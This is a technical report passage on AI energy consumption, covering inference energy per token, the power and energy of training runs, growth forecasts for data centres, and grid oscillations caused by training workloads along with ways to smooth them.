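Chung and colleagues measured a three- to fivefold drop in energy per token as batches grew, steep at first and then levelling off. For one Qwen 3 coding model, energy per token had nearly levelled off at a batch size of about 512. For the much larger DeepSeek R1, it was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in the memory of eight B200s. Niu and colleagues found the steepest drop between batch sizes of 32 and 256.

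Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the same effect for a whole server with two of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. They sent chat requests to Qwen3.8-27B at five different rates and let vLLM form the batches:

| Requests per second | Server power (W) | Output tokens per second | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1,265 | 595 | 2.13 |
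| 4 | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1,354 | 1,449 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

The server drew only 16% more power at the highest request rate than at the lowest, while producing 3.7 times as many tokens. Most of the saving in energy per token came by four requests per second. Between 8 and 16 requests per second, output rose by only 3%, so many of the additional requests probably had to queue. Going from 8 to 16 would save about 2% of the energy per token but make users wait longer.

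Batching a few short prompts can add almost no delay. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that an H100 processed one 512-token prompt in 25.2 milliseconds and a batch of four in 28.7, while efficiency rose from 85 to 220 prompt tokens per joule. With a batch of eight 4,096-token prompts, the time rose to 1,176 milliseconds and efficiency fell to 48 tokens per joule.

Limits on delay and memory often determine the batch size an operator can use. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most 50 milliseconds between tokens, one model used 53% less energy on two H100s than on a single newer B200, because the two H100s could meet that limit with a batch of 128 and the B200 with only 64. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B fitted on one H100 with a batch of at most 64. Adding a second H100 allowed a batch of 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%.

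### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps. Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, one at a time, with its reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, the model produced 10,506 tokens and the whole server used 313 kJ per problem, compared with 5,991 tokens and 178 kJ with it off. Energy per token differed by less than 1%, so nearly all the additional energy came from the longer output. Capping each GPU at 400 watts did not slow the model, as expected when memory bandwidth limits decoding, but a 300-watt cap made it three times slower and raised the energy per token 2.5-fold.

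Longer reasoning improves accuracy much more on some types of question than on others. Vellaisamy and colleagues limited an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to 64 or 1,024 reasoning tokens. With the higher limit, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 26% to 69%, and the model used 7.4 times as much energy per question. On school science questions, accuracy rose from 90% to 94%, and the model used 4.3 times as much energy.

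A larger model can reach the same accuracy with less energy. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, asked a Llama model with 1 billion weights to reason step by step on a multiple-choice test that normally needs a one-token answer. Reasoning increased its energy use more than a hundredfold. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, answering directly, was more accurate and used 35–65% more energy than the small model without reasoning.

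An agent is a model that works through a task in many turns, running commands and reading the results between them. Luo and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as an agent to fix software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified test, one task at a time. Across 50 tasks, the whole server used an average of 2,989 kJ, or 0.83 kWh, per task. That was 58.4 J per output token, 63 times as much as in the busiest chat test.

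Most of this gap comes from running one request at a time. The server also handled the mathematics problems one at a time, and they took 29.8 J per token, 32 times the chat figure. Growing prompts and waiting for tools account for the remaining factor of about two. A provider that served many agents at once could probably avoid much of the 32-fold increase.

During tool calls, the power of the two GPUs fell from about 800 to about 150 watts while the CPUs kept working. Average power hardly changed as the conversation grew, but energy per turn rose because later turns took longer. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prefill, since the model has to process an ever longer history.

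### Is prefill negligible?

Wang and colleagues concluded from tests on a single A100 that prefill uses almost no energy, so long prompts add little to energy use. When they fixed the output at 256 tokens and lengthened the input from 16 to 2,048, the energy stayed at about 440 J, within 2%. When they varied the output instead, each additional token added 1.72 J. They sampled the GPU's power every 100 milliseconds and subtracted its idle power.

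Their method was poorly suited to detecting a short prefill. The same team separately measured about 0.031 milliseconds of prefill per input token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, 2,048 tokens take 64 milliseconds, less than one sampling interval, and would use about 26 J, or 6% of the total, even at the chip's full 400 watts. An input of 8,192 tokens could use up to 100 J, and one of 32,000 tokens about 400 J, almost as much as generating the 256-token answer. These last two figures are rough extrapolations, but they suggest the finding holds only for short prompts.

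Tests with longer prompts and larger batches support the same conclusion. In the example with 2,048-token prompts, E_fixed equals the energy of about 49 decode steps, or 83% of the energy of a 10-token answer and 9% of the energy of a 512-token answer. Vellaisamy and colleagues also measured the same model with 4,096-token prompts. A line through their results for 10 and 512 output tokens puts E_fixed at about 1,100 J, four times its value for 2,048-token prompts. Niu and colleagues found that lengthening prompts from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per output token of Llama 3 70B.

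Prefill's share of energy use also grows when operators use large batches, because batching greatly reduces the energy used for decode but saves little when processing a long prompt. For 10-token answers, increasing the batch from one request to 16 cut energy per token 6.3-fold with 512-token prompts but only 1.17-fold with 4,096-token prompts.

Prefill is therefore a small part of the work when a short question gets a long answer, and a large part when a model summarises a report, searches documents or runs an agent with a long history. Operators can reduce it by keeping the KV cache from an earlier turn. Wang and colleagues found that prefill time depends on the number of tokens not already in the cache, so an agent's next turn may need to process only the newest text. Vellaisamy and colleagues used random prompts without reusing a cache, so their figures are closer to what it takes to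 process a new document.

### Real traffic, idle machines and closed models

Bench tests that process one request at a time can rank models under identical conditions, but they overstate the energy use of a busy commercial service, which processes requests in batches. Chung and colleagues point out that AI Energy Score, a benchmark by the AI company Hugging Face, fixes the batch at one request, which inflates its results. Wilhelm and colleagues used the same setting to treat all models alike. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests with 512-token answers, a 1-billion-weight model used 3.7 to 11 times as much energy per token when it processed one request at a time as when it processed 16 together.

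A test with a permanently full batch has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the quiet periods and spare machines of a real service. Vellaisamy and colleagues estimated that keeping a model loaded on the GPU accounted for a median of 52% of the energy used during the requests they analysed, and 79% for short single requests. Their figures exclude the energy the GPU uses between requests, whereas Google's figure for its production service includes idle machines.

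GPU sensors also don't measure the energy used by the rest of the server. Luo and colleagues found that GPUs accounted for 55–59% of their server's energy, so the whole server used about 1.75 times as much as its GPUs. Applying that multiplier to ML.ENERGY's average conversation would raise its energy from 184 J to about 320 J. A building with a PUE of 1.09 would raise it further to about 350 J, or 0.1 Wh. The multiplier differs between servers, and Luo and colleagues' machine had two powerful CPUs for only two GPUs. They measured server energy with sensors on the main board and did not check the readings against an external meter.

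Outsiders can run these tests only on models with published weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1. They usually do not know how many weights a closed model has, which chips it runs on or what batch sizes it uses, so they cannot tell which bench result is closest to its electricity use.

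## Reconstructing the power and energy of training runs

Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, one of the largest or most capable of its time. Outsiders instead estimate the training run's power and energy from what the developer discloses about the chips and how many hours they were used.

### Chips, hours and overhead

power = number of chips × power per chip × server factor × PUE

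energy = power × time

The server factor is the power of all the IT equipment divided by the power of the accelerators alone, so it covers host CPUs, memory, fans and network switches. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips rated at 0.7 kW each, with a server factor of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2. The site draws 100,000 × 0.7 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 126,000 kW, or 126 MW. Over 90 days (2,160 hours) it uses about 272 GWh.

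Some developers publish accelerator-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. This figure is enough to estimate energy but not power. The 216 million accelerator-hours in the example could also come from 200,000 chips running for 45 days, which would need a grid connection twice as large.

Analysts also have to distinguish peak power from average power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development, uses a server factor of 2.03 for H100s at full power, then multiplies it by about three quarters, the average share of peak power that training servers draw. This gives 1.52, so the factor of 1.5 in the example describes average power. At its peak, the same site would draw about 170 MW. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, puts the peak for 100,000 H100s at around 150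 MW.

### Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, lists 30.84 million H100-hours. At 0.7 kW per chip, a server factor of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2, the run used about 39 GWh. As a check, Meta's 16,000 H100s running for the 90 days that EPRI gives would total 34.6 million H100-hours, 12% more than the model card lists. Average power was about 20 MW.

The largest training run with a public energy estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run. Developers have very probably trained larger models since, but have not disclosed enough for a comparable estimate. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had said about its previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far the company had scaled up. With the factors above, the energy comes to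 about 315 GWh, which Epoch AI rounds to 310. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, that is as much energy as 4,000 Americans use in a year, counting all forms of energy, including fuel.

The answer depends heavily on what the analyst counts:

| Power counted per H100 | kW | Llama 3.1 405B (GWh) | Grok 4 (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip at its rating | 0.70 | 22 | 172 |
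| Server average measured by Newkirk and colleagues | 0.96 | 30 | 236 |
| Whole site, average (Epoch AI's factors) | 1.28 | 39 | 315 |
| Whole site, peak (Epoch AI's factors) | 1.71 | 53 | 420 |

The server average comes from the 64-server benchmark run of a model with 175 billion weights. It excludes building overhead and the network between servers. Applying a PUE of 1.2 raises the Grok 4 figure to about 283 GWh, within 10% of Epoch AI's estimate. The peak row overstates energy by a third because it assumes the site runs at peak power throughout.

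The chip-hours are less certain than the power per chip. Epoch AI calls xAI's public statements vague, and its own figures imply unusually high chip utilization. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 246 million H100-hours, which works out to about 565 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak. EPRI gives 30–40% as typical for large runs. At 35%, the same computation would take about 400 million H100-hours and 510 GWh. xAI may have used its chips unusually efficiently or done part of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which raises the peak, but the operation count or the hours could also be wrong.

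The other inputs matter to different degrees:

- **Number of chips.** EPRI could not establish how many GPUs were running at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis when the company trained Grok 4. With 100,000 H100s, the run would have taken 102 days at an average of 128 MW. With 200,000, it would have taken 51 days at 256 MW. The energy is the same.
- **Power per chip.** Operators can cap it, as Meta planned to do at 80% of the maximum on its GB200 cluster.
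- **Server factor.** The 10.2 kW rating of an eight-H100 server is 1.8 times that of its GPUs. The network adds more, and its share differs between clusters.
- **PUE.** EPRI gives 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI sites, so an assumption of 1.2 is probably within about 8% of the true value.

The same method gives a rough figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. EPRI estimates that its cluster drew 22 MW and cites reports that training took 90 to 100 days. At three quarters of peak power, a 95-day run would use about 38 GWh, close to the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B and an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4. Training a capable model can take far less power. EPRI estimates about 3 MW for DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation.

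### How long a run lasts

Frontier training runs have become longer because developers use larger sites mainly to train larger models. EPRI gives 90 days for Llama 3.1 405B, around 120 for Grok 3 and 180 for Falcon-180B, the longest disclosed among recent large models. Training is sometimes described as a burst of a few days, which would be accurate for an old model on a new site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or one every 31 hours.

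Failures interrupt long training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. Thanks to checkpoints, the cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

These dates describe pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so this stage puts a different load on the chips than pretraining does, and developers may run it on different clusters. EPRI cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said companies were rapidly scaling up this stage and might need millions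 of chips for it.

According to Ostrovsky, the experiments that precede a final training run use several times as much computation as the run itself. Estimates such as Epoch AI's for Grok 4 leave out these experiments. Sholto Douglas, a reinforcement learning researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before committing to a long pretraining run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports.

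A utility therefore should not expect the load to disappear when a run ends. The chips are too expensive to leave idle, so operators move them to other work. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built to train Grok.

Competition limits how long a training run can last. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who is still training on old hardware. EPRI cites a 2022 calculation that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months for this reason. If run length kept growing by 26% a year from 100 days, it would reach 400 days in six years. EPRI expects growth to slow well before that because companies want to release new models quickly.

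### Why power per run has doubled each year

EPRI reports that the power needed to train the ten largest models of the day has grown 2.1-fold a year over 15 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.3. It estimates each model's power from the peak capacity of the servers and the building, so this is growth in the size of the electrical load and not in energy. The growth splits into three parts:

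growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

Developers have increased the computation used to train frontier models about fourfold a year, because models have kept improving with more of it. Power has grown more slowly because, for the same computation, longer runs need fewer chips at once and more efficient chips do more operations per watt. With runs lengthening by 26% a year and efficiency rising by 40%, the formula gives an annual growth factor for power of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27.

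The inputs vary with the sample. The 40% annual gain in energy efficiency comes from nine widely used AI chips, while a broader set of 47 GPUs improved by only 26% a year. Run length grew by 26% a year among notable models since 2010, but by about 50% a year among frontier models since 2018. If computation grew 4.2-fold a year, run length by 50% and efficiency by 40%, power would have doubled annually. Different samples thus lead to similar growth rates for power, partly because much of the data comes from the same database.

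Data on computing clusters give a similar growth rate without any assumption about run length. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems, and Epoch AI found that the power of the leading ones had doubled every year. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so it may be missing some large systems.

Recent data on single sites show faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of these rates implies an efficiency gain of about 40% a year, the same as EPRI's figure for leading chips.

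### The 2025 forecast

EPRI forecast that the largest training runs would draw 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The forecast starts from a trend value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. It assumes that each year computation grows 4.2-fold (interval 3.6 to 4.9), efficiency improves by 33–52%, and run length increases by only 10–20%. The higher efficiency figure allows for a switch to 8-bit training. Repeated draws from these ranges gave a median growth in power of 2.6-fold a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.2 and 2.9. At those two percentile rates, power would rise from 80 MW to about 4 GW and 16 GW in five years.

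The forecast growth in power is faster than the historical trend because EPRI assumes run length will grow more slowly. Developers would then need more chips at once to finish the same computation. They could instead accept less computation, which EPRI treats as a major uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, and that this source of growth may run out around 2027. EPRI did not model in detail whether utilities and power plants could supply such loads, and it considers the upper end of the forecast range less likely to be achievable.

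By the same arithmetic, the largest run at the start of 2027 would draw roughly 400 to 700 MW. In August 2026, Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's database, still put the largest published run at just over 100 MW. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because developers disclose little about their newest models and a run appears in the data only months after it began. The data centers themselves provide better evidence.

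### Tracking gigawatt campuses from satellites

Epoch AI looks for large AI data centres in company announcements, news reports and databases, then studies satellite images, building and environmental permits and sometimes drone or thermal images. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes two ways to estimate a site's IT power from this evidence. If the type and number of chips are known, analysts multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise they use the capacity of the cooling equipment visible outside the building, which indicates how much power the servers could draw because nearly all of that power becomes heat. A site with 100 units that each remove 2 MW of heat could cool about 200 MW of IT equipment, or less if some units are spares.

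Counting chips is more reliable, but companies often don't disclose the number. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW could easily be 720 or 1,400 MW. The dates are also approximate, because new images and permits arrive at irregular intervals.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's estimates for the three largest sites were:

| Site | Current IT power (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) |
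|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 1,925 by 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,531 by 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (for OpenAI) | 824 | – |

The error range is wider than the gaps between the sites, so their ranking is uncertain, but their growth is much clearer. Abilene had about 300 MW in operation in April 2026, and its estimated capacity had almost tripled by November.

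New Carlisle would draw about 1.2 GW with cooling included, at the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for companies such as Amazon. One site can therefore already carry a run of the size that EPRI forecast for 2028. It is less clear whether any developer has used a whole site for one run. Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at the same time, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Colossus 2 also supplies computing power to Anthropic under an agreement that covers about 325,000 GPUs. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed four companies as users. The power of a campus is an upper limit for any run confined to that campus, and the run may draw only a small fraction of it.

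EPRI's forecast for 2030, which starts at 4 GW, looks harder to meet at one site. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. But the list includes only projects under construction, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so developers could still start a 4 GW site in time. Anthropic made a more ambitious forecast in 2025, predicting that frontier runs would need 5 GW by 2027, spread over several connected data centres.

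### Splitting a run across distant sites

Few places on the grid can supply several gigawatts to one customer. A developer could instead build smaller data centres where power is available and connect them with optical fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 10 GW training run of this kind. There are a dozen sites in its summary but 23 in its detailed example, each next to a gas power plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Many such plants run only when demand peaks. A 4,800 km fibre network would connect the sites.

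Each site holds a copy of the model, processes its share of every batch, and then exchanges gradients with the other sites, as a single accelerator does in an ordinary run. Gradients give the direction and size of the change to each weight. The method works only if exchanging gradients takes much less time than computing them.

Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion weights and training data of 2,000 trillion tokens. Batches of 1.1 billion tokens would require about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has 4.8 seconds for each update, and the exchange should add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second. Its duration has two parts:

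exchange time = size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth + signal delay

At 16 bits per weight, the gradients total 1.15 quadrillion bits. A link carrying 6 quadrillion bits per second would send them in 0.19 seconds. Light in the fibre takes another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km, so the total is about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The bandwidth is 30 times that of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

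Developers have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. EPRI reports that Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models in data centres in several metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI cites a test in which Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 km apart. Reinforcement learning is easier to split than pretraining, because sites can generate attempts at tasks independently and exchange data less often.

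The example shows that the network need not prevent a 10 GW run, but practical problems remain. Each link can fail, and the software for restarting and coordinating the run becomes more complex. The developer needs permits in many jurisdictions, and a new training method that requires more communication might work only at a single site. Sites that rely on spare capacity at peaking plants would also have to reduce their power at times. Epoch AI cites a study which found that the US grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres if they did so for about 22 hours a year. In a synchronised run, a site that slows down makes the others wait unless the software gives it less work.

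Splitting a run across sites spreads the load but does not reduce the total energy used. Each of the 23 sites would still draw as much power as a large AI data centre does today, but no single utility would have to supply 10 GW. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power, and to use distant sites mainly for runs above 10 GW.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this approach. In one second, a 10-gigabit-per-second business line could send the gradients of a model with only about 560 million weights. Some groups train models on scattered computers using methods that exchange less data. Their runs are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI considers it unlikely that they will reach frontier-scale computing power this decade.

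## Recordings of power swings during training

Recordings from operating sites show that a large training run's power draw can rise and fall every few seconds for days. Average power is enough to estimate the run's energy use, but generators on the grid have to follow the load from second to second.

### The training iteration as a power cycle

Training repeats a short routine called an iteration. In the forward pass, each accelerator runs its share of the batch through the model to make predictions. In the backward pass, it works backward from the errors in those predictions to calculate the gradients. Both passes are mostly compute-bound, so the chips draw power close to their TDP.

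The accelerators then exchange gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all the chips and gives every chip the total. During the exchange, most of the arithmetic units are inactive, and a chip's power can fall close to its idle level. All the chips then update the weights and begin the next forward pass at almost the same moment, and power climbs back towards TDP. Less often, power also dips while the software saves a checkpoint.

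The shared timing matters more than the size of each chip's dip. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 chips typically varies by 250 watts around its average. If the chips' power rises and falls at unrelated times, most of the variation cancels out and the total varies by about √10,000 × 250 watts, or 25 kW. If it rises and falls in step, the total varies by 10,000 × 250 watts, or 2.5 MW. *EasyRider* estimates that a job on 50,000 H100s might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, counting only the chips.

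Developers can make the dips shallower by letting the chips calculate while they exchange data, but most jobs still pause at the end of each iteration. They could also let chips update the weights without waiting for one another. The chips' power use would then no longer rise and fall together, but the finished model can be less accurate.

### Recordings from production clusters

In August 2025, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published a recording of this cycle in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025). They recorded the power draw of a large training job on racks of H100 servers and split the power curve into regular waves of different frequencies. Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or between one cycle every five seconds and three cycles a second.

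They say the largest jobs swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts, but they do not identify the recorded job or say how many GPUs it used. The recording therefore shows how often power swings, but not by how many megawatts. *EasyRider* uses the same curve as test data and finds that its deepest dips are about 22 seconds apart, so the curve also contains an oscillation of about 0.045 Hz, well below the main frequency band.

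The speed of each change is a separate problem. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows the power curve of a 40 MW cluster of H100s. Its power changed fastest, at 193.7 MW per second, when a fault stopped the job. At that rate, a 30 MW drop takes about 0.15 seconds. A modern 200 MW gas turbine may manage only 0.5 MW per second, so it would need a minute to match that drop. In practice many generators share the adjustment, but none can react within a fraction of a second by burning less fuel.

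The frequency of the swings also varies between jobs, because a larger model or batch takes longer to process. Mughees and colleagues describe communication pauses that recur every 25 to 50 milliseconds (20–40 Hz). Fast changes are weaker by the time they reach the grid, because server power supplies hold their input current steady for one or two cycles of the grid's alternating current.

### A year of grid measurements in Virginia

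Utilities can observe training from outside the building with phasor measurement units, which typically report the voltage and current at a substation 30 or 60 times a second. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, has these measurements for a 100 MW data centre from June 2024, the month the centre opened.

Dominion began to study it because of a false alarm. In July 2025 a transmission line went out of service, leaving a group of substations dependent on one remaining line. Power on that line swung by 10 to 15 MW, repeatedly triggering warnings that the line was at 90% of capacity. The swings looked like a kind of instability Dominion had seen before, in which equipment controls and a weakened grid react to each other and sustain an oscillation.

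Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*. The swings had a main frequency of 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, with weaker waves at multiples of that frequency. The team compared the lines in the area and traced the swings to one of the data centre's two connections. When they examined the whole day, they found that the data centre had been cycling in the same way earlier and that its pattern did not change when the line failed. The outage had only shifted the entire cycle onto one line. The cycling had happened to pause shortly before the outage, so it seemed to start when the line failed.

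The nearest power plant, with four gas turbines and a capacity of 700 MW, showed no relevant response. The swings spread over several lines and transformers at the next large substation, so only a small part reached any single generator.

Over the full year, the site's power swings shifted between several rhythms, each lasting at least several days. A 0.7 Hz cycle dominated in the summer of 2024 and never returned. The most common cycle was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared only after almost a year. A second paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), identifies the site as an AI training load and describes how abruptly the rhythm can change. On 22 July 2025, the waves at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz disappeared. During three hours earlier that month, a slow, steady cycle overlapped with five bursts of faster activity at up to 7 Hz. A utility that studies a site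 for one week may therefore plan for a rhythm that is gone the next week.

The swings were only 10–15% of the site's rated power, much smaller than the dips in individual chips' power. Electrical measurements cannot show why, but the site may have been running several jobs at once, or its operator may already have been smoothing the load.

### Why the grid responds to certain frequencies

All the generators on a grid turn in step. They slow down slightly when load rises and speed up when it falls. The lines between them act like springs, so a disturbance makes the generators swing against one another at natural frequencies that depend on their mass and the length of the lines. These swings normally die out within seconds, which is called damping.

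A load that rises and falls at a natural frequency adds a little energy in every cycle, much as well-timed pushes build up the movement of a playground swing. The oscillation grows until damping removes as much energy per cycle as the load adds. For a simple oscillator,

movement at resonance ÷ movement under a steady push of the same size = 1 ÷ (2 × damping ratio)

The damping ratio measures how quickly a swing dies out. At a ratio of 5%, the movement is ten times as large as under a steady push of the same size, and at 1% it is fifty times as large. A modest load swing can therefore matter in a poorly damped part of the grid.

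Choukse and colleagues distinguish three frequency ranges. Below about 1 Hz, whole regions of a grid can swing against each other across long transmission lines. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring power plants, or generators within one plant, can swing against each other. The recorded training cycles fall mainly in these two ranges. From about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz, the shaft of a single generating unit can twist. A large steam turbine has several sections on one shaft with the generator at the end, and the sections can twist against each other. Repeated twisting at a natural frequency fatigues the metal and could eventually break the shaft.

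A slow training cycle can still contain fast components. If power jumps between two levels, the curve is close to a square wave, which is the sum of a main wave and weaker waves at multiples of its frequency, called harmonics. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, use the standard formula. When the high and low phases are equally long, only the odd harmonics (h = 1, 3, 5 and so on) remain:

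size of harmonic h = 4 × half the swing ÷ (h × π)

### Limits in megawatts

Some utilities now limit power swings by frequency. Southern Company, which supplies much of the south-eastern United States, caps the variation in a large site's power at 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. Each cap applies separately to every 0.1 Hz slice, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* (Fuller, 2026) explains that the lower band covers swings between regions and between nearby plants, while the upper band covers the twisting of generator shafts. Southern Company had signed contracts for 10 GW of large loads by June 2026.

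Krajacic and colleagues' example load, which alternates between 50% and 100% of its rating once a second, would exceed these limits at a 100 MW site. Half the swing is 25 MW, so the main wave, at 1 Hz, has an amplitude of 4 × 25 ÷ π, or about 32 MW, more than three times the limit. The third harmonic, at 3 Hz, is about 10.6 MW, just over the limit. The seventh, at 7 Hz, is about 4.5 MW, which exceeds the stricter limit of the upper band. A real site's harmonics would be somewhat smaller because its power does not change instantly.

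A square-wave load could swing by at most about 16 MW from top to bottom while keeping its main wave below 10 MW. The Virginia site's swings of 10 to 15 MW would just pass if the utility, like the formula, measures the size of a wave from its midpoint. The limit is the same for sites of any size, so a 1 GW site could vary by only about 1.6% of its load.

Utilities may also limit how many megawatts per second a site can add or shed, which matters most at the start and end of a job. They may limit how far its power can vary from a set level within a short period, which matters most during the run.

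### Filling the dips with extra computation

The quickest remedy is to run extra work on idle GPUs. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU's activity and runs matrix multiplications whenever the training job pauses. It can hold a GPU's power as high as its thermal design power (TDP). The results of the multiplications are not used, so the added electricity is wasted.

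Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, which could still add up to five days to a 100-day run. It also occupies processor cores on the host, because it has to read each GPU's activity every millisecond. The filler and the training job share part of the GPU's software, so if one crashes, the other can too. In a rented cluster, the cloud company cannot add such a program without the customer's cooperation.

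The filler program also has to detect when training resumes, or it will compete with training for the GPU. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes how the cloud company Oracle does this. The software sends the GPU a stream of tiny tasks and times them. A task returns quickly from an idle GPU but has to queue on a busy one. Each measurement combines about a hundred tasks and takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. Two measurements are enough to detect a change, so the program reacts in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle reports minimal slowdown but gives no figure, and the test it shows uses an artificial workload. Engineers have to calibrate the timing thresholds for each type of machine.

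### A power floor in the chip

Nvidia built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power level and a limit on how fast power may rise or fall. When the training job pauses, the chip keeps drawing the minimum. After the job ends, the chip stays at that level for a set time and then ramps down gradually. The training software needs no changes, and a cloud company can control the settings from outside the customer's system.

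Like filler work, the floor wastes energy. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor of 90% of TDP on their recorded H100 job and found that total energy rose by 10.5%. The same percentage increase on the estimated 39 GWh for Llama 3.1 405B would add about 4 GWh. A lower floor would waste less energy but leave larger swings.

The smoothing function also wears out, and the chip has a counter that tracks its remaining life. Choukse and colleagues call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle puts the service life of Nvidia's built-in smoothing at one to two years, depending on use. Neither provides test data. Nvidia engineers contributed to the first estimate, and Oracle was presenting an alternative.

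Even the chip's highest power floor cannot keep a job within a tight limit on power swings. Suppose a utility allows a 100 MW training job to vary within a 10 MW band, and the chips account for all of the job's power. The highest floor is 90% of TDP, so power can fall to 90 MW. Chips can also exceed their TDP for about 50 milliseconds, and operators cannot cap these peaks below 110% of TDP, so power can rise to 110 MW. The resulting 20 MW band is twice what the utility allows.

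Power supplies in the rack normally absorb peaks this short. Without the peaks, power still ranges from 90 to 100 MW, which uses up the whole band. The operator could add filler work to raise the minimum further, which would waste more energy, or store energy in the rack.

### Storage in the rack

A battery or a bank of capacitors can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. The grid then supplies close to the average power, which lowers the site's peak, and the only energy wasted is the small loss in charging and discharging. Choukse and colleagues favour putting storage in each rack, because a battery at the edge of the site shields the grid from the swings but not the equipment between the battery and the racks.

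Smoothing power swings between training iterations takes little storage because each iteration lasts only seconds, but smoothing the drop at the end of a job takes more. If a 100 kW rack's power drops by 80 kW for one second, a battery has to absorb 80 kJ, or 22 Wh. If the job stops and the power drawn from the grid must fall gradually over half a minute, the battery has to absorb more than ten times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore propose using storage for the swings between iterations and the chip's own power floor for the start and end of jobs.

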